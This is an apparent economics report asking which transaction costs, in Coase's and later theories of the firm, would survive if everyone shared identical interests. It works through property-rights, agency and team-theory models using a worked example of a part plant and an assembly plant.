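# Which transaction costs survive when all participants share identical interests

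## The question and the terms it needs

The theory of the firm is the part of economics that studies why companies exist, how large they grow, and which activities they carry out themselves instead of buying from other companies. It began with a puzzle in the economist Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Economists of the time described an economy in which prices draw labour and materials to wherever they are worth most, with nobody in charge. Inside a company, however, a workman moves from one department to another because someone orders him to, not because relative prices have changed. If prices can direct production, Coase asked, "why is there any organisation?"

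Coase answered that using prices has a cost, chiefly that of finding out what they are and negotiating contracts, and that an employer who directs people saves part of this cost. Directing people also has a cost, which tends to rise as a manager takes on more. So a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market or leaving it to another firm. Decades later Holmstrom and Roberts, in *Boundaries of the Firm Revisited*, still counted the existence and scope of firms as the central questions of the field.

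Many of the transaction costs that economists have examined arise because people want different things. A supplier wants a high price and the buyer a low one, and an employee may prefer an easier day than the owner had in mind. If everyone involved wanted exactly the same thing, nobody would haggle or cheat, and the costs of haggling and cheating would disappear. The question is whether any other transaction costs would remain, and whether they would still give a reason for separate firms. The answer matters because, according to Allen's *Transaction Costs* (1999), without such costs a coin toss could decide how much firms borrow and whether firms exist at all.

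### Costs, contracts and know-how

A transaction cost is a resource that people use to arrange, adjust or check an exchange or joint work, rather than to do the work itself. If two engineers spend a morning agreeing on the width of a bolt hole, that morning is a transaction cost, unlike the time they then spend drilling.

Economists have never settled on one definition of transaction costs. Allen observes that Coase gave only examples, and that two rival definitions developed later. The first defines transaction costs as the costs of transferring property rights, so an economy consisting of a single giant firm would have none, even if its managers spent many hours in meetings. The second defines them as the costs of establishing and maintaining property rights, which include the costs of guarding property against people who would take it. Neither definition suits the present question, because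 each largely answers it in advance. Transfer costs between two firms disappear when the firms merge, and most costs of establishing and maintaining property rights disappear when nobody is tempted to take anything.

At the other extreme, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts define transaction costs very broadly in their chapter of Alt and Shepsle (1990), *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*. They count deciding, planning, negotiating, changing plans, resolving disputes and making sure that people perform, plus every loss that follows from a bad joint decision. Their term therefore covers anything that makes one way of organising work better than another. Tadelis and Williamson (2011), in *Theories of Firm and Market Organization*, recall the standing complaint that so broad a concept can explain any anomaly after the fact. The definition above is narrower. It counts what people spend on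 arranging the work, and treats losses from arranging it badly as a separate quantity to weigh against that spending. The line between arranging and doing the work is still rough, since a new machine may cut the labour needed for each part but require much tighter scheduling.

Allen relays the economist Steven Cheung's remark that Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, had plenty to find out but no transaction costs until Friday arrived. This report is about the case where Friday wants exactly what Crusoe wants.

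Bounded rationality means limits on how much a decision-maker can notice, remember and work out. A scheduler with forty jobs and six machines cannot compare every possible order of work before the morning shift, so they pick a decent one. Herbert Simon described people as "intendedly rational, but limitedly so". According to Foss and Klein (2005), in *The Theory of the Firm and Its Critics*, economists of the firm have mostly used the idea to explain why contracts have gaps.

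An incomplete contract is an agreement that does not say what happens in every circumstance. For example, a supply contract may fix the price and monthly quantity of a part but not say what happens if the right grade of steel is no longer sold. Milgrom and Roberts, in the Alt and Shepsle volume, give several reasons why contracts for future work always have such gaps. People cannot foresee everything, and even when they can foresee a problem, it is often cheaper to deal with it when it comes. Ordinary language is ambiguous, and adding fine distinctions can create new overlaps. Finally, a court can enforce only those terms that depend on facts both parties know and the court can verify. All of these reasons except the last, which assumes that the parties might end up in a dispute, apply just as well to people who agree about everything.

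Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder can use but cannot fully put into words. For example, a press operator may hear that a die is slipping but be unable to write an instruction that would let a newcomer hear it. A trade secret is different because its holder could write it down but prefers not to. A change of goals might lead the holder to share a trade secret, but it would not enable the operator to write that instruction.

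### Three lines that people call the boundary of the firm

The ownership boundary separates the assets that one legal owner controls from those that another controls. Foss and Klein use "boundaries of the firm" in this sense, and they treat ownership as the right to make any decisions that contracts leave open.

People also use the phrase for the limit of authority, the line around those whose work a given manager may direct. Coase mainly thought of the firm this way. In his account, an employee agrees, for a certain pay, to obey an employer's directions within certain limits. Simon later formalized this idea in a model, described by Tadelis and Williamson, in which a worker lets the boss choose any action within the worker's "area of acceptance" but does not take orders outside it. Milgrom and Roberts, in Alt and Shepsle, also regard central authority, rather than the pattern of ownership,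 as what distinguishes a firm. One of their reasons is that a theory built on physical assets explains little about law practices, consultancies and software companies, whose only significant assets are the working relationships among their staff.

A unit boundary is the line between groups that communicate closely and groups that do not, regardless of who owns them. The closest research is on work teams within companies, and *The Economic Analysis of Teams* (Levenson, 2011) surveys it. These teams share one employer, so the boundaries between them cannot be ownership boundaries.

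These lines often don't coincide. Coase mentions weavers in the Lancashire cotton trade who could rent power and shop-room and get looms and yarn on credit. They depended on other people's property, but nobody directed their work. Coase adds that a department store's management may assign floor space to the various sections or let them bid for it. If they bid, a price allocates space within a single store. The unit boundary doesn't always match the others either. A technician on the payroll of an outside computer-services company may sit all day with the client's accountants, while two of the client's own divisions rarely talk to each other.

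So an explanation of one line need not explain the others. If two groups of engineers have a hundred details to settle each week, that is a reason to seat them together, but it does not determine who should own the building. Foss and Klein argue that team theory, the study of groups with one shared goal, does not explain where ownership stops, because an explanation of ownership has to start from contracts with gaps. Anyone who argues that firms would survive among people with identical interests therefore has to specify which lines would survive.

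### What counts as identical interests

Participants have identical interests when every one of them ranks all outcomes the same way, counting everyone's effort and expense and not only the joint output. The members of an organisation, as Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, sets out, typically differ in what they control, in what they know and in what they want. A team, in the sense that the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner gave the word, is a group in which the differences in control and knowledge remain and the difference in wants is gone. In the language of game theory it is a game in which all players have the same payoff function:

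uᵢ(a, ω) = v(a, ω) for every member i

Here *a* lists the actions of all the members and ω is the state of the world, which each member may see only in part. Identical interests also require the members to rank gambles the same way. Two managers who both prefer more profit to less can still disagree about a risky order if one is more cautious.

Marschak and Radner's wording, which Levenson quotes, is "an organization the members of which have only common interests". The word "only" excludes many groups that most people would call united.

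Take colleagues who share the output equally but each bear the cost of their own effort. Ui writes the payoff of member i in such a firm as

gᵢ(a) = v(a)/n − cᵢ(aᵢ)

where v(a) is now the total value that the firm produces, n is the number of members and cᵢ(aᵢ) is the private cost of what member i does. Everyone here wants more output. But a member who puts in an extra hour bears the whole cost of it and collects one nth of the value, so each would rather that somebody else put in the hour. Their rankings differ.

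A group with a shared bonus can behave much like a team, which makes the case easy to misread. Let f(a) = v(a)/n − Σcᵢ(aᵢ), which subtracts every member's costs. When one member changes his or her action, the other members' costs don't change, so f changes by exactly as much as that member's own payoff. Ui uses this fact to show that the group has the same equilibria as a true team whose members all pursue f. But f is the wrong goal, because the members' payoffs add up to v(a) − Σcᵢ(aᵢ), and f gives output only 1/n of the weight it has in that total. The group can therefore be free of quarrels and still do too little work.

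Honest people can still have different interests. Two trustees of a charity may tell each other the truth and keep every promise, but if one cares most about clinics and the other about schools, they still have to bargain over the budget every spring. Neither is guilty of opportunism, Oliver Williamson's term for self-interest pursued with guile. People's goals can differ in many ways that involve no opportunism, and Allen accordingly notes that individual honesty does not necessarily eliminate transaction costs.

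A harder case is people who share a goal but do not know it. Two officials both want flood warnings to go out as early and as accurately as possible, and they would rank every outcome alike, but each suspects the other of protecting a department's reputation. Each therefore asks for documents and checks the other's figures, and they take much the same precautions as two rivals would. Formal models of the firm exclude this situation because, as Foss and Klein point out, they assume that payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. Identical interests in the strict sense include this knowledge, and without it, matching goals may do little to reduce transaction costs.

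Identical interests do not imply identical information or identical beliefs. Radner (2018), in a dictionary entry on teams, describes the members as having "common interests and beliefs" and as acting on possibly different information. Common beliefs need to be a separate condition. Suppose two farm partners want exactly the same things. If one has walked the low field and found it wet, it takes a conversation to share that information with the other. But after they have pooled everything they know, one may still think a dry summer more likely than the other does. They will then favour different crops even though their interests are identical.

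### Two plants and a test

This report applies the theories to a common example, in which one plant makes a part and another assembles it into a finished product. The part plant chooses how many parts to make and to what dimensions, and its staff see the state of their own machines and the cost of materials. The assembly plant chooses which model to build and how fast, and its staff see the customers' orders. Parts that come late, or in the wrong number or size, go to waste or hold up the line. The plants are first equipped for each other, then costs and orders become known, and then the two sides settle quantities and deliveries.

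Tadelis and Williamson give a good reason to study two stages of production instead of a boss and a worker. Employees make a component whether a company produces it or buys it, so their presence cannot show what belongs inside the firm. Using two plants also lets the three boundaries vary separately. The plants may have one owner or two, a single manager may or may not direct both, and their engineers may share an office or exchange a letter once a month.

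Real pairs of this kind have been explained in quite different ways. In the 1920s Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors, refused to build plants next to those of its customer. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, whose account Milgrom and Roberts retell in Alt and Shepsle, argued that Fisher had reason to fear the move because General Motors could afterwards have forced its margins down. Boeing had another company, Vought, design and build the fuselage of its Dreamliner aircraft. According to Tadelis and Williamson, the programme ran into long delays, and in July 2009 Boeing brought the work in-house by acquisition to improve coordination. This seems to be a problem of coordination rather than conflict, unlike the Fisher case. Yet Tadelis and Williamson also class Boeing and Vought as two companies that had come to depend on each other, a situation in which conflict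 might be expected, and the bare facts don't show how much of the delay came from conflict and how much from poor coordination.

A thought experiment can separate conflicting interests from the other sources of transaction costs that the cases mix with them. In it, everyone has the same payoff, the total value of the product less everybody's costs, and everyone knows this. Everything else stays the same, including what each person sees and controls, how much anyone can work out, and how much words can convey. We can then check which steps of each explanation still hold. In the Fisher Body story, a plant next door to General Motors would still lose much of its value if General Motors stopped buying, and the contract would still have gaps. But a demand for a lower price would only move money between people who do not mind which of them holds it, so it would no longer give Fisher a reason to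 avoid building there. An explanation that fails under shared interests may still be correct about existing companies, whose owners and staff do want different things.

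## Theory: explanations of the firm that depend on conflicting goals

Giving the two plants a single payoff can weaken an explanation of the firm in two ways. It can remove the cost on which the explanation relies, or it can make that cost the same size whether the plants belong to one company or two, so that it is no reason to prefer either arrangement. Williamson (2009) made the second point about transaction costs in general in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*. He argued that showing a cost is large is not enough "unless these costs differ among modes", such as markets and hierarchies.

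### Coase's costs, one at a time

Coase began with the cost of discovering the relevant prices, which specialists who sell price information can reduce but never eliminate. Suppose the assembly plant asks what 400 brackets would cost by Thursday. The part plant's quote depends on what the brackets will cost to make and on how much it hopes to get for them. A buyer who suspects the quote is inflated collects rival quotes and may hire an engineer to estimate the true cost. If the plants had the same payoff, the part plant would report its true cost, and the buyer would ask elsewhere only to see whether someone could make the brackets more cheaply. But somebody would still have to work out that cost, and the figure would soon go out of date because it depends on which machines are free that week.

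Coase's next cost is negotiating a separate contract for every exchange. Suppose the plants spend six hours agreeing on an order, four on the price and two on hole sizes and delivery dates. The price only determines who gets the money, so if they shared one payoff, they would no longer need those four hours but would still need the other two. In real negotiations the two parts are harder to separate, since a seller may hold back an early delivery date to get a better price.

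Of these explanations, Coase's argument about long contracts relies least on conflicting goals. A buyer may want a year's supply but be unable to forecast the details. The supplier may not care which of several things it does, while the buyer cares but does not yet know which to ask for. They therefore agree on limits and let the buyer fill in the details later. Coase says that a firm may result when the buyer directs the work in this way. The argument doesn't require anyone to cheat or haggle, and the buyer would still not know its future needs if both parties had identical interests.

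Most of the limits in the contract do not survive. A supplier wants them because a buyer with other goals might demand weekend work and refuse to pay extra for it. A buyer who counted the supplier's lost weekend as its own loss would ask for weekend work only when it was worth that loss. The plants would need to settle who decides, but would not need a list of forbidden requests, except perhaps as a reminder of what the machines cannot do. Coase adds that people may choose a long-term contract because of their attitude to risk. A fixed price moves risk from one plant to the other, which makes no difference if both count every gain and loss equally.

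A sales tax can give companies a reason to merge, because it applies when one company sells parts to another but not when parts move between departments of one company. Quotas and price controls can have the same effect. Coase notes that such rules could create firms that had no other reason to exist, although he doubts that they explain firms in general. If two separately owned plants trade parts worth £1,000 and the tax is 5 per cent, they save £50 by merging, and they would want to save it even if they agreed about everything. But the government loses the same £50, so if it shared the plants' payoff too, the tax would give them no reason to merge. This explanation therefore requires a conflict between the plants and the government, but not between the plants themselves.

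Coase also had to explain why one giant firm does not take over all production. He pointed out that as a firm takes on more work, directing it costs more, and the person in charge may make poorer use of labour and materials. He expected both problems to grow as transactions became more scattered and varied, and as prices became more likely to change. Some people will also work for less in a small business because they like to run their own. None of this requires conflicting goals. Even people who share identical interests can prefer independence, since their common payoff includes the discomfort any of them feels working under someone else.

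These limits mostly apply to the person who directs the work, though, not the person who owns the assets. One owner could hire two managers and give each a plant, and two owners with the same payoff could let one manager direct both plants. Coase compares a firm's costs with those of another entrepreneur, but when interests are identical, it is hard to see how another entrepreneur differs from another manager in the same company.

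### Effort that nobody can measure

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz's *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972) begins with two men lifting cargo into a truck. The total weight loaded is easy to measure, but it does not show how much each man lifted. A man who shirks gets the full benefit of working less but bears only part of the lost pay, so both men shirk. The proposed solution is a monitor who watches the men, can hire and dismiss them, and keeps whatever income remains after paying them, which gives him a reason not to shirk himself. Alchian and Demsetz argued that this arrangement is the classical owner-run firm.

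If the loaders were a team in Marschak and Radner's sense, each would rest only when the rest was worth more than the cargo he would otherwise have lifted. The total weight would still not show who lifted what, but nobody would need to know that to set pay. Watching the men would still be useful, because one might lift badly without realising it or be better at driving the truck. A foreman on any kind of wage could do the watching, so he would not have to be the owner.

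Members who share output equally but bear their own effort costs do too little work, as Ui's formula for such a group implies. Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that no other way of dividing the output solves this free-riding problem if nobody can observe effort and the members' shares always add up to the whole output. Effort is at its best level when each member's last bit of effort adds exactly as much output as it costs, but a self-interested member stops when their own share of the added output equals the cost. The two levels match only if each member receives the whole of any extra output, which is impossible when the members' shares must add up to the total.

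Suppose two workers choose efforts a₁ and a₂, which together produce 10(a₁ + a₂) and cost them a₁²/2 and a₂²/2. The best choice is 10 each, which gives an output of 200, total costs of 100 and a net gain of 100. If they share the output equally, each worker receives only 5 for each unit of effort and so chooses an effort of 5. Output is then 100, total costs are 25 and the net gain is 75.

Holmström's remedy is an outsider who takes everything if output falls below 200 and nothing otherwise. If one worker chooses 10, the other can also choose 10 and receive 100 at a cost of 50, or do less and receive nothing. On this account, an owner is useful as someone who can keep the money when the workers miss the target, and doesn't have to watch anybody. Workers with a common payoff would each maximise

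10(a₁ + a₂) − a₁²/2 − a₂²/2

and choose 10 without the threat, so the outsider would have nothing to do.

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) applies similar reasoning to managers and shareholders. Suppose a founder sells 30 per cent of a company but still runs it. A luxurious office costs the company £100,000 and is worth £80,000 to the founder. A sole owner would refuse it, but the founder now bears only £70,000 of the cost and buys it, wasting £20,000. Investors foresee this and pay less for their shares. The paper divides agency costs into what the owners spend on monitoring, what the manager spends on reassuring them (by paying for an audit, for instance), and the loss that remains despite both. A founder who counted the investors' £30,000 as a cost to themselves would refuse the office, and all three kinds of cost would disappear. The founder might still choose a bad factory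 site out of ignorance, but an audit designed to catch self-dealing would not prevent that.

Williamson (1993), in *Opportunism and its Critics*, sets out the standard agency model, in which output X(e, θ) depends on the agent's effort, e, and on circumstances the agent does not control, θ. The principal, for whom the agent works, sees only the output. Tying pay closely to output encourages effort but exposes the agent to bad luck, and a cautious agent demands extra pay for bearing it. If the principal and agent share the same payoff, the agent works the right amount and it doesn't matter who bears the bad luck. But the principal still can't see θ, so someone has to report it. For example, if a worn die caused Tuesday's low output, planners at the assembly plant need to know before they plan Wednesday's work.

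Agency theory was in any case a doubtful guide to the boundary between two plants. Williamson objects that treating one of two trading companies as more cautious than the other is often contrived, and that the model assumes a contract that anticipates everything that could happen later. Jensen and Meckling themselves regarded the firm as a legal device that links many contracts, and saw little point in asking what lies inside it.

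### Ownership and the supplier's investment

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) and Hart and John Moore's *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990) present a theory of how far ownership extends. The theory starts from the owner's right to make the decisions that contracts leave open. This right affects how well each side does if they fall out.

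Suppose the asset is the part plant's press line. The two plants are separate firms if the part plant's manager, the supplier, owns it, and a single firm with the supplier as an employee if the assembly plant owns it. Before anyone knows the orders, the supplier invests an amount x in learning to make the part for this product. The investment costs the supplier x²/2 and raises the joint value by 10x. The two sides cannot write a contract about x, because no court could measure it. They then bargain over the value, and in this model bargaining costs nothing and always ends in agreement.

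The best investment for the two sides together maximises 10x − x²/2. One more unit of x adds 10 to the value and about x to the cost, so the net gain rises until x = 10. The value is then 100, the cost 50 and the net gain 50.

Now suppose that the assembly plant owns the press line and both sides are self-interested. If they fell out, the supplier would have the know-how but no press, and the assembly plant would have a press but not the know-how. Neither could get anything out of x alone, so they split the 10x evenly, and the supplier's payoff is

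5x − x²/2

The supplier stops at x = 5 because it ignores the half of the value that goes to the assembly plant. At that point the value is 50, the cost is 12.5 and the joint net gain is 37.5.

If the supplier owns the press line, it could earn 6x by working for other customers. Staying together is worth 10x, which is 4x more, and the two sides split that difference evenly. The supplier therefore receives 6x + 2x = 8x, and its payoff is

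8x − x²/2

The supplier invests 8. The value is 80, the cost is 32 and the joint net gain is 48. Ownership improves the investment only because the supplier could leave, though it never does. The exact figure depends on how people bargain. If an outside offer mattered only when it beat an even split, the supplier would receive 6x, invest 6 and produce a net gain of 42, which is still more than 37.5.

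The assembly plant may also have investments to make, in which case it may be the better owner of the press line. Suppose it invests y at a cost of y²/2, each unit of y adds 20 to the joint value, and owning the press line improves its bargaining position in the same proportion as it does the supplier's. By the same steps, the plant invests 16 if it owns the press line, for a net gain of 192, and 10 if it does not, for a net gain of 150. The total net gain from both sides' investments is 229.5 if the plant owns the press line and 198 if the supplier does. The theory thus predicts that which side should own the asset, and whether there should be one firm or two, depends on whose investment matters more.

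With identical interests, the supplier's payoff is 10x − x²/2 whoever owns the press line, so it invests 10 and the net gain is 50. Threatening to leave would be pointless, since leaving would destroy 4x of value that the supplier wants as much as anyone does. The contract still has gaps and the court still can't measure x, but neither affects the investment.

The interests need not match exactly for most of this effect to appear. Suppose each side values a pound in the other's pocket at w pounds, where w is between 0 and 1. The bargaining still produces the same split, but the supplier now invests 5 + 5w without the press line and 8 + 2w with it. The difference in net gain between the two kinds of ownership is

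10.5(1 − w)²

It is 10.5 when w is 0, about 2.6 when w is one half, and about 0.1 when w is 0.9. So in this example, participants who nearly share a payoff have almost no reason to care who owns the asset.

A supplier can share the goal and still not know how much the investment is worth. If it wrongly believes that each unit of x adds 6 instead of 10, it invests 6, and the net gain is 42. That is less than the 48 from a selfish supplier who knows the true figure and owns the press line. Communicating the true figure to the supplier would fix the problem.

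### Gibbons's four theories

In *Four Formal(izable) Theories of the Firm?*, Robert Gibbons (2005) sorted the main explanations into theories of rent-seeking, property rights, incentive systems and adaptation. The property-rights theory is worked through above.

In the rent-seeking theory, partners who depend on each other waste resources fighting over the gains. Suppose a press is worth 100 with its present customer and 30 with anyone else. The two sides can dispute the difference of 70, and each may spend 15 on lawyers, delays or a spare supplier to improve its position. Merging the plants could save some or all of the combined 30 spent on this. The waste occurs during bargaining, whereas in the property-rights model bargaining is free and the loss occurs earlier, when the supplier invests too little. If the plants shared one payoff, as in the Fisher Body case, neither would spend anything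 to get more of the 70, though the press would still be worth only 30 if the product failed.

The incentive-system theory, which builds on work by Holmström and Paul Milgrom, treats ownership as one of several ways to balance a person's attention between tasks. A company can count the parts a press operator makes but can't easily measure how well the operator looks after the press. An operator who is paid per part and does not own the press may wear it out. It can therefore make sense for the operator either to own the press and be paid per part, like an independent contractor, or to not own it and earn a steady wage, like an employee. An operator who shared everyone's payoff would take proper care of the press under either arrangement.

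The adaptation theory concerns decisions that people have to make after circumstances become known, when there may be no time to bargain. Gibbons traces the idea to Simon's model of employment, in which the boss chooses the task later, and to parts of Williamson's work. When goals conflict, it matters who holds the right to decide, because that person will favour themselves. This problem disappears when everyone has the same payoff, but the decision still has to fit the circumstances.

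For example, suppose the best width for a flange is either 2 or 8 millimetres, with equal probability, depending on which model customers order. Only the assembly plant sees the orders, and the loss is the square of the error. Without that information, the part plant does best by choosing 5, and it loses 9 either way. A message from the assembly plant prevents the loss and is worth sending if it costs less than 9. If the plants had conflicting goals, the assembly plant might ask for 8 every time, and the part plant would learn to ignore it. With identical interests, the part plant can believe the message, but sending and reading it still has a cost.

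Williamson, too, came to treat adaptation as the main purpose of economic organisation. His lecture distinguishes two kinds. Friedrich Hayek admired how people respond separately to a change in prices, and Chester Barnard, a business executive who wrote about management, described how administrators deliberately adjust several activities together. Both kinds can be useful without conflict, but Williamson's reason for moving coordinated adaptation inside a firm depends on it. In his account, two companies that have come to depend on each other stop cooperating when a large disturbance raises the stakes, and common ownership with a single boss restores order. If they kept cooperating, they would still have to adapt but could do so as separate companies.

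Williamson also uses conflict to explain why firms are limited in size. He asks why a large company cannot do everything that several small ones can do, and more. The large company could leave each part alone and step in only when coordination brought a net gain, a policy he calls selective intervention. If this worked, a merger could never make things worse, and everything would end up in one firm.

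Williamson answers that the policy depends on four promises that nobody can be relied on to keep. The buying company promises that the acquired plant will keep receiving its own earnings, and the plant's staff promise to take good care of equipment that now belongs to the buyer. The buyer also promises to intervene only when there is a net gain, and to report that gain honestly and share it as agreed. But the buyer controls the accounts and can shift income to itself, and careless use of the equipment may not show until much later.

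If everyone shared one payoff, the promises about earnings and sharing would not matter, and nobody would want to break the promise about care. The buyer would intend to intervene only when it helped, although it might misjudge when that was. A single owner could therefore run both plants at least as well as two separate owners. But separate owners could just as easily arrange the coordination that a common boss would provide, so the argument gives no reason for either large or small firms.

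### Whether a promise would be enough

In 1993, Williamson argued more directly that firms depend on conflict: "But for opportunism, most forms of complex contracting and hierarchy vanish." He accepts that limited foresight leaves gaps in contracts, but argues that the gaps would cause no trouble among people who keep their word. They would promise at the outset to disclose all relevant information candidly and to cooperate while carrying out and renewing the contract, a promise Williamson calls a "general clause". After a surprise, they would quickly return to an arrangement that neither could improve without harming the other. If the right grade of steel became unavailable, for example, the supplier would tell the buyer at once, and they would agree on the best substitute.

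Williamson thinks a dishonest minority is enough to make safeguards against opportunism worthwhile, especially as it is hard to tell in advance who belongs to it. He does not think that most people are opportunistic most of the time. For many questions, he says, the main concern is the limits on what people can know and work out, and he names team theory as a study of these limits. He also values codes and other aids to communication as much as protection against opportunism.

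Hodgson (2004), in *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist*, quotes a stronger statement by Williamson from 1999, that the differences in incentives, control and contract law between forms of organisation "all vanish if opportunism is zeroed out". Everyone would then pursue the same objective with the same commitment, and private firms, public bureaus and markets would all adopt whatever practices worked best. But honest people can have different objectives, as the two charity trustees with different priorities show. The 1999 argument therefore assumes identical interests, although it is presented as an argument about honesty.

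Hodgson's reply divides the process of giving an instruction into five stages: the speaker's intention (X1), the words used to express it (X2), the recipient's understanding of those words (X3), the recipient's decision about what to do (X4), and the result of the recipient's action (X5). The meaning can change at every step, but opportunism can enter only between X3 and X4, when the recipient decides whether to follow the instruction as understood. Even then, an honest recipient may depart from the instruction because it seems immoral or bad for the company.

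One of Hodgson's relatives, a British personal assistant at an American company, showed her boss a one-page document, and the boss told her to "post it". She thought this meant mailing it, but the boss wanted it on the notice board. Neither had a selfish aim. Much the same could happen between the two plants, even though everyone wants the bolts to fit. The assembly manager wants room for a thicker bolt (X1) and asks for "slightly wider" holes (X2). The manager means half a millimetre, but the part plant understands a tenth (X3). The operator sets the drill accordingly (X4), and a worn bit makes the holes narrower still (X5).

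A more detailed contract would not entirely remove the problem, because people can misread even a complete description. Hodgson therefore thinks managers should act as educators at least as much as policemen, building shared aims and a shared understanding of words. He also warns that heavy monitoring can destroy the trust on which open communication depends. Monitoring may also achieve little when managers know less about the work than the workers do. Hodgson cites Alanson Minkler's 1993 work on firms in which managers could observe workers' every action at no cost and still not know how to interpret it.

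Hodgson does not apply this argument to people with identical interests, a case he sets aside as unrealistic before introducing the five stages. In a footnote he grants that if people shared exactly the same aims and knew it, consulting each other or letting one of them decide might be enough: "No more than minimal governance would be necessary." He attributes this to their shared aims, not to the absence of opportunism, since two people could each pursue their own interest with guile and still want the same thing.

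He seems to concede more in that footnote than his argument requires. Three of the four changes (from intention to words, from words to understanding, and from decision to result) can happen without any difference in aims. Consulting each other can also take a lot of time. Clearing up one unclear message may take five minutes, but two plants that exchange 500 such messages a week would spend more than 40 hours on them.

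Still, Hodgson shows that misunderstandings would remain, but not that common ownership would reduce them. He does not measure how often they happen, and he allows that markets and networks may also correct them, perhaps depending on how long people have dealt with each other. Williamson's 1999 argument is strong here. If a weekly meeting of engineers prevents most misunderstandings, two companies with the same goal will hold the meeting, just as two departments of one company would. Common ownership then has no purpose unless it makes communication cheaper in itself, which some theories based on knowledge, direction and shared codes try to show. But even if Williamson is right, the meeting still has a cost, and someone must still decide which engineers should attend.

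| Explanation | Step that uses conflict | What survives with one payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Finding prices | Sellers inflate their quotations and buyers check them | Working out current costs and passing them on |
| Negotiating | Each side tries to get a larger share | Settling sizes, quantities and dates |
| Long contracts | Suppliers want protection from later demands, and each side wants to avoid risk | Leaving details open until someone knows them |
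| Taxes and regulation | The plants gain what the government loses | A reason to merge, unless the government shares the payoff |
| Limits to management | None | A limit on how much one person can direct, but not on how much one owner can own |
| Monitoring (Alchian and Demsetz) | Workers rest at each other's expense | Watching for mistakes and unused talent |
| Free-riding (Holmström) | Each worker ignores the others' share of the output | Nothing that needs an outside owner |
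| Agency cost (Jensen and Meckling) | The manager ignores part of the investors' loss | Errors due to ignorance |
| Property rights (Grossman, Hart and Moore) | The supplier ignores the other side's share of the value | Gaps in contracts and mistaken investments, whoever owns the asset |
| Rent-seeking | The partners spend money fighting over the gains | The risk that specialised equipment loses its use |
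| Incentive systems | The operator neglects what nobody measures | No reason to prefer an employee to a contractor |
| Adaptation | Whoever decides favours their own side | Getting information to whoever decides, in time |
| Limits to selective intervention | Owners and staff break their promises | Interventions that a well-meaning boss misjudges |

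## Theory: what a team with one goal still has to pay for

Even if the two plants shared one payoff, the assembly manager would not know about a worn die until someone reported it. Marschak and Radner began developing team theory in the 1950s to work out what such ignorance costs and how much it is worth spending to reduce it.

Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, contrasts Marschak's team theory with earlier work on planning and prices. Economists had assumed that information is costly to send, since otherwise everyone could send everything to one office, which could compute the best plan. Yet they looked for procedures that would still reach the best plan, as if the cost were almost nothing. Marschak instead limited what people could tell each other and asked how well they could do within that limit.

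### One payoff, different information

The model starts with a state of the world, ω, and everyone knows how likely each state is. Member i sees only a signal, yᵢ = ηᵢ(ω), and acts on it by a rule, aᵢ = αᵢ(yᵢ), which the team settles in advance. The team looks for the rules that make the expected payoff

E[v(α₁(y₁), …, αₙ(yₙ), ω)]

as high as possible. To value a message, we find the best rules with it and without it and compare the two expected payoffs. The theory does not supply the cost of sending the message, which Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, regard as its main weakness.

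In the two plants, let x₁ be the pace of work that would suit the part plant best this week, and x₂ the pace that would suit the assembly plant, both measured from the usual pace. The two are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The managers choose paces a₁ and a₂, and the team loses

(a₁ − x₁)² + (a₂ − x₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)²

The first two terms are the cost of running each plant at the wrong pace for its own machines or orders. The third is the cost of a mismatch between the plants, when parts pile up or run short.

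If both managers follow a plan fixed in advance, they do best with a₁ = a₂ = 0. The plants then stay coordinated, but each incurs a loss equal to the full variance of its own condition, so the expected loss is 2.00.

If each manager sees only the condition of their own plant and sends no messages, the parts manager picks the a₁ that minimises the expected loss given x₁. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2a₁ = x₁ + E[a₂]. Since a₂ is 0 on average, a₁ = x₁/2, and by the same steps a₂ = x₂/2. Each manager goes only halfway towards the pace that would suit their plant, because the other plant cannot adjust its pace to match. Falling short of that pace adds 1/4 to the expected loss at each plant, and the mismatch of (x₁ − x₂)/2 between the plants adds 1/2, for a total of 1.00.

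Suppose the parts manager tells the assembly manager x₁. The assembly manager can then work out a₁ and sets a₂ = (x₂ + a₁)/2. Because the parts manager knows that the assembly plant will adjust its pace toward a₁, he sets a₁ closer to x₁ than before: 2a₁ = x₁ + a₁/2, so a₁ = 2x₁/3. The parts plant misses its best pace by x₁/3, which costs 1/9. The assembly plant's miss and the mismatch between the plants both equal x₁/3 − x₂/2, and each costs 1/9 + 1/4. The total cost is 0.83.

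If both managers share what they see, they solve 2a₁ − a₂ = x₁ and 2a₂ − a₁ = x₂ together. Each of the three gaps then has size (x₁ − x₂)/3 and costs 2/9, for a total of 0.67.

| What the managers know | Part plant's pace | Assembly plant's pace | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this week | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Their own plant only | x₁/2 | x₂/2 | 1.00 |
| The assembly manager also knows x₁ | 2x₁/3 | x₁/3 + x₂/2 | 0.83 |
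| Both conditions | (2x₁ + x₂)/3 | (x₁ + 2x₂)/3 | 0.67 |

Each message is therefore worth 0.17. If a unit of loss is £1,000, the managers should exchange figures as long as each message takes less than about £167 of their time. The remaining loss of 0.67 arises because a different pace would suit each plant and they have to compromise. It is not a transaction cost, and more messages would not reduce it.

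Part of the first message's value comes from how the sender acts after sending it. If the parts manager had kept to x₁/2, the loss would have fallen only to 0.875. So the message is worth more when the sender can count on its arrival.

Better information cannot lower a team's expected payoff, because the person who receives it can act as before. Ui notes that this fails in some groups whose members have different goals. But even in a team, somebody has to spend time reading the information. Marschak and Radner studied a way to reduce that time called management by exception, in which people act alone until someone sees something abnormal and calls a meeting. In the example, a meeting at which both managers share everything saves (x₁² + x₂² + x₁x₂)/6, which averages 0.33, so a weekly meeting that costs 0.4 is not worth holding. But a parts manager who finds that x₁ = 2 can expect a meeting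 to save 0.83, and should call one.

### Stuck with the worse of two plans

Marschak and Radner called a set of rules person-by-person optimal if no member can raise the team's payoff by changing only their own rule. A team's best set of rules always meets this condition, but worse sets can meet it too.

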